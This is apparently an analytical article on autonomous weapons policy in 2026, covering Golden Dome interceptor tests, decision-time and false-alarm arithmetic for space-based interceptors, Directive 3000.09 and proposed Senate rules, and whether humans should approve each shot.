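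The Pentagon gave a more modest account in August. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Golden Dome's vice director, said the programme's first two tests were meant to check software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). They also covered longer distances than earlier tests. One, presumably the test Hegseth had announced, took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. General Guetlein told Aerospace America that this test was only "a fraction" of what the programme had to deliver by 2028. Bigger tests were to follow over the next year if Congress provided the money.

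The June test is good evidence that the software can pass targets from sensors to weapons. It is little evidence of how well this would work in a real attack, because Hegseth did not say how many targets there were or what they did to avoid being hit. Gibson said the programme wants to "learn where failure is", but the test defeated every target, so it did not show where the system fails. Hegseth praised the soldiers who took part but did not say whether they approved each shot, so it is also unclear what "autonomously" meant.

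Drones and cruise missiles also test decision-making much less than ICBMs in their boost phase do. Even a ground radar gives about two and a half minutes' warning of a low-flying cruise missile, ten times the release time an orbital interceptor may need.

### A decision within 15 seconds

The American Physical Society allows 65 seconds before the defender fires at a liquid-fuelled ICBM, with about 45 for the missile to climb above the cloud and 20 for the defender to work out what it is and where it is going. For a solid-fuelled ICBM, the two steps take 30 and 15 seconds. Modelling by Lair and colleagues suggests that the Congressional Budget Office assumed a total of about 15 seconds. They say that firing that soon would require a breakthrough in sensors and a highly automated command system.

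Software can shorten only part of that time. If a solid-fuelled missile climbs 7 km in 30 seconds at a steady acceleration, then after 15 seconds it has climbed

7 km × (15 ÷ 30)² = 1.75 km.

The liquid-fuelled missile is only about 800 metres up. On an overcast day, both may still be below the cloud, where infrared satellites cannot detect them, however fast the computers are. Even in clear weather, the missile has barely begun to turn towards its target.

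At that point a space rocket can look exactly like a missile. Russia's Dnepr, which carried satellites, used the first two stages of the SS-18 ICBM and took off from the same silos, so a defender could not have told the two apart by their exhaust. The defender could have told them apart later by their paths, or beforehand if Russia had announced the launch.

A wrong shot could become likely over the life of a constellation even if the software were very good. Suppose other countries launch 150 peaceful rockets a year and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. It would then fire at

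150 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 3

peaceful rockets in 20 years. If the chance of a real ICBM attack were 1% a year, the expected number of attacks in that time would be 0.2, so there would be 15 false alarms for every real attack. These inputs are hypothetical, but false alarms will outnumber attacks unless the error rate is extremely low.

An opponent could also deliberately cause false alarms by launching research rockets. If the defence fired two interceptors at each rocket, each false alarm would cost the United States $44 million at the budget office's price.

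### What a mistake would cost

The worst mistake an interceptor drone is likely to make is hitting a friendly aircraft. Ukraine uses helicopters as well as fighters against attack drones, and a helicopter is slow enough for an interceptor to catch. The crew could die and the air force would lose an expensive helicopter, but the damage would be limited to that, and commanders could change their procedures the next day. People make such mistakes too. Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15Es.

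Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth that if an American autonomous weapon killed allied soldiers or civilians, the host country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An adversary might therefore try to trick a hastily introduced weapon into causing such an incident.

A mistaken shot from orbit could destroy a Russian or Chinese rocket carrying astronauts, a satellite or a test warhead. That country's leaders would then have to decide whether the United States had begun a war. When tensions were low, they would probably ask for an explanation first, since a country starting a nuclear war would not begin by shooting down a single space rocket. In a crisis, they might take it as the first shot of an attack on their missile force. The probability of nuclear war might still be low, but no mistake by an interceptor drone carries a comparable risk.

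Mistakes by drones are also easier to measure. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below one in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 consecutive trials without an error. Ukraine flew roughly 9,800 interceptor sorties in March 2026, so at that rate a fully automated fleet could complete 3,000 trials in nine or ten days. Engineers could test an orbital system on foreign launches without firing, but at 150 launches a year, 3,000 trials would take 20 years. Simulations could supply more cases, but only of situations the engineers had thought of.

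### American rules in late 2026

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that still lacks a clear definition. It does not require a person to approve each shot. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The 2023 revision added a flowchart of the approvals a new weapon needs and a working group to help developers get them, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

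Senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts some weapons that work under an operator's supervision, including those that defend a staffed base or ship against sudden or massed attacks. Interceptor drones around an American base could qualify. A constellation that defends a whole country is hard to describe as local defence, so it would probably need the full review if it chose its own targets.

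A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected its target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons able to act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy keeps an operator involved. A policy change could make them autonomous without any change to the hardware. CSIS wants the definition to cover command software as well as the weapons it directs. Under that definition, Golden Dome's software would itself be an autonomous weapon if it chose targets and ordered the shots.

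On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text was apparently still in force.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. That ban would not cover an orbital interceptor, which carries no warhead, even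 though a mistaken shot could lead to nuclear war.

It was uncertain whether the Senate draft would become law. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. The Pentagon had proposed cutting the budget of its independent testing office by two thirds, although the Senate draft relied on that office to check that autonomous weapons work.

In November, Hegseth issued guidance to speed up the Pentagon's buying and fielding of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A December memo set deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

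### Should a person approve each shot?

Supporters of human approval argue that a person can notice what the software was never trained to recognise, and that somebody must be responsible for the result. Opponents reply that approval takes time, needs a working radio link and may become a formality. An operator who approves a target every 15 seconds during a mass attack has little time to question the software. CSIS expects AI to be necessary because people cannot keep up with the data, and warns that Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in combat.

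Requiring an operator's approval has little effect on how much area interceptor drones can defend. If an operator takes five extra seconds to confirm a jet drone flying at 500 km/h, the strip that a crew can guard shrinks by 5%, from 16 km to 15.2 km. Against propeller-driven Shaheds, the strip does not shrink at all, because the interceptor's range is what limits it. The delay is worthwhile because a glance at the camera image is often enough to tell a Shahed from a helicopter. The argument for full autonomy is stronger when Russia jams the link or sends more drones than the operators can handle. Even then, a commander could allow it only in an area that friendly aircraft had left.

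If space-based interceptors fired 20 seconds after a missile's launch instead of 15, to give a person time to decide, defending against a missile that burns for three minutes would take about 6% more satellites. But the person would learn almost nothing in those five seconds, because the missile would still be only a few kilometres up. Human judgment is more useful before the launch, when officials can consider whether there is a crisis and whether the other country has announced a space launch. They could then authorise automatic fire over a particular region for a limited time. This would reduce the risk to peaceful launches, but the system would be switched off during a surprise attack.

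A person could also call off an attack after the interceptor had fired. In the budget office's design, an average interceptor within reach is about 430 km from the missile and takes 108 seconds to get there at 4 km/s. If it fires 15 seconds after the missile launches, it would hit at 123 seconds. The American Physical Society expects a usable track of a liquid-fuelled missile at 65 seconds, which leaves a person almost a minute to call off the attack. Interceptors closer to the missile would leave less time unless they waited before firing.

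Recalling interceptors would be affordable only if false alarms were rare. Firing two at each of 150 foreign launches a year and then calling them off would use up 300 satellites, worth $6.6 billion. The launching country might also see the interceptors coming and not know they would turn away. Designers would also have to decide what an interceptor does if it loses contact with the ground. If it continues, jamming could prevent officials from calling it off a peaceful rocket. If it breaks off, an attacker could protect an ICBM by jamming the link.
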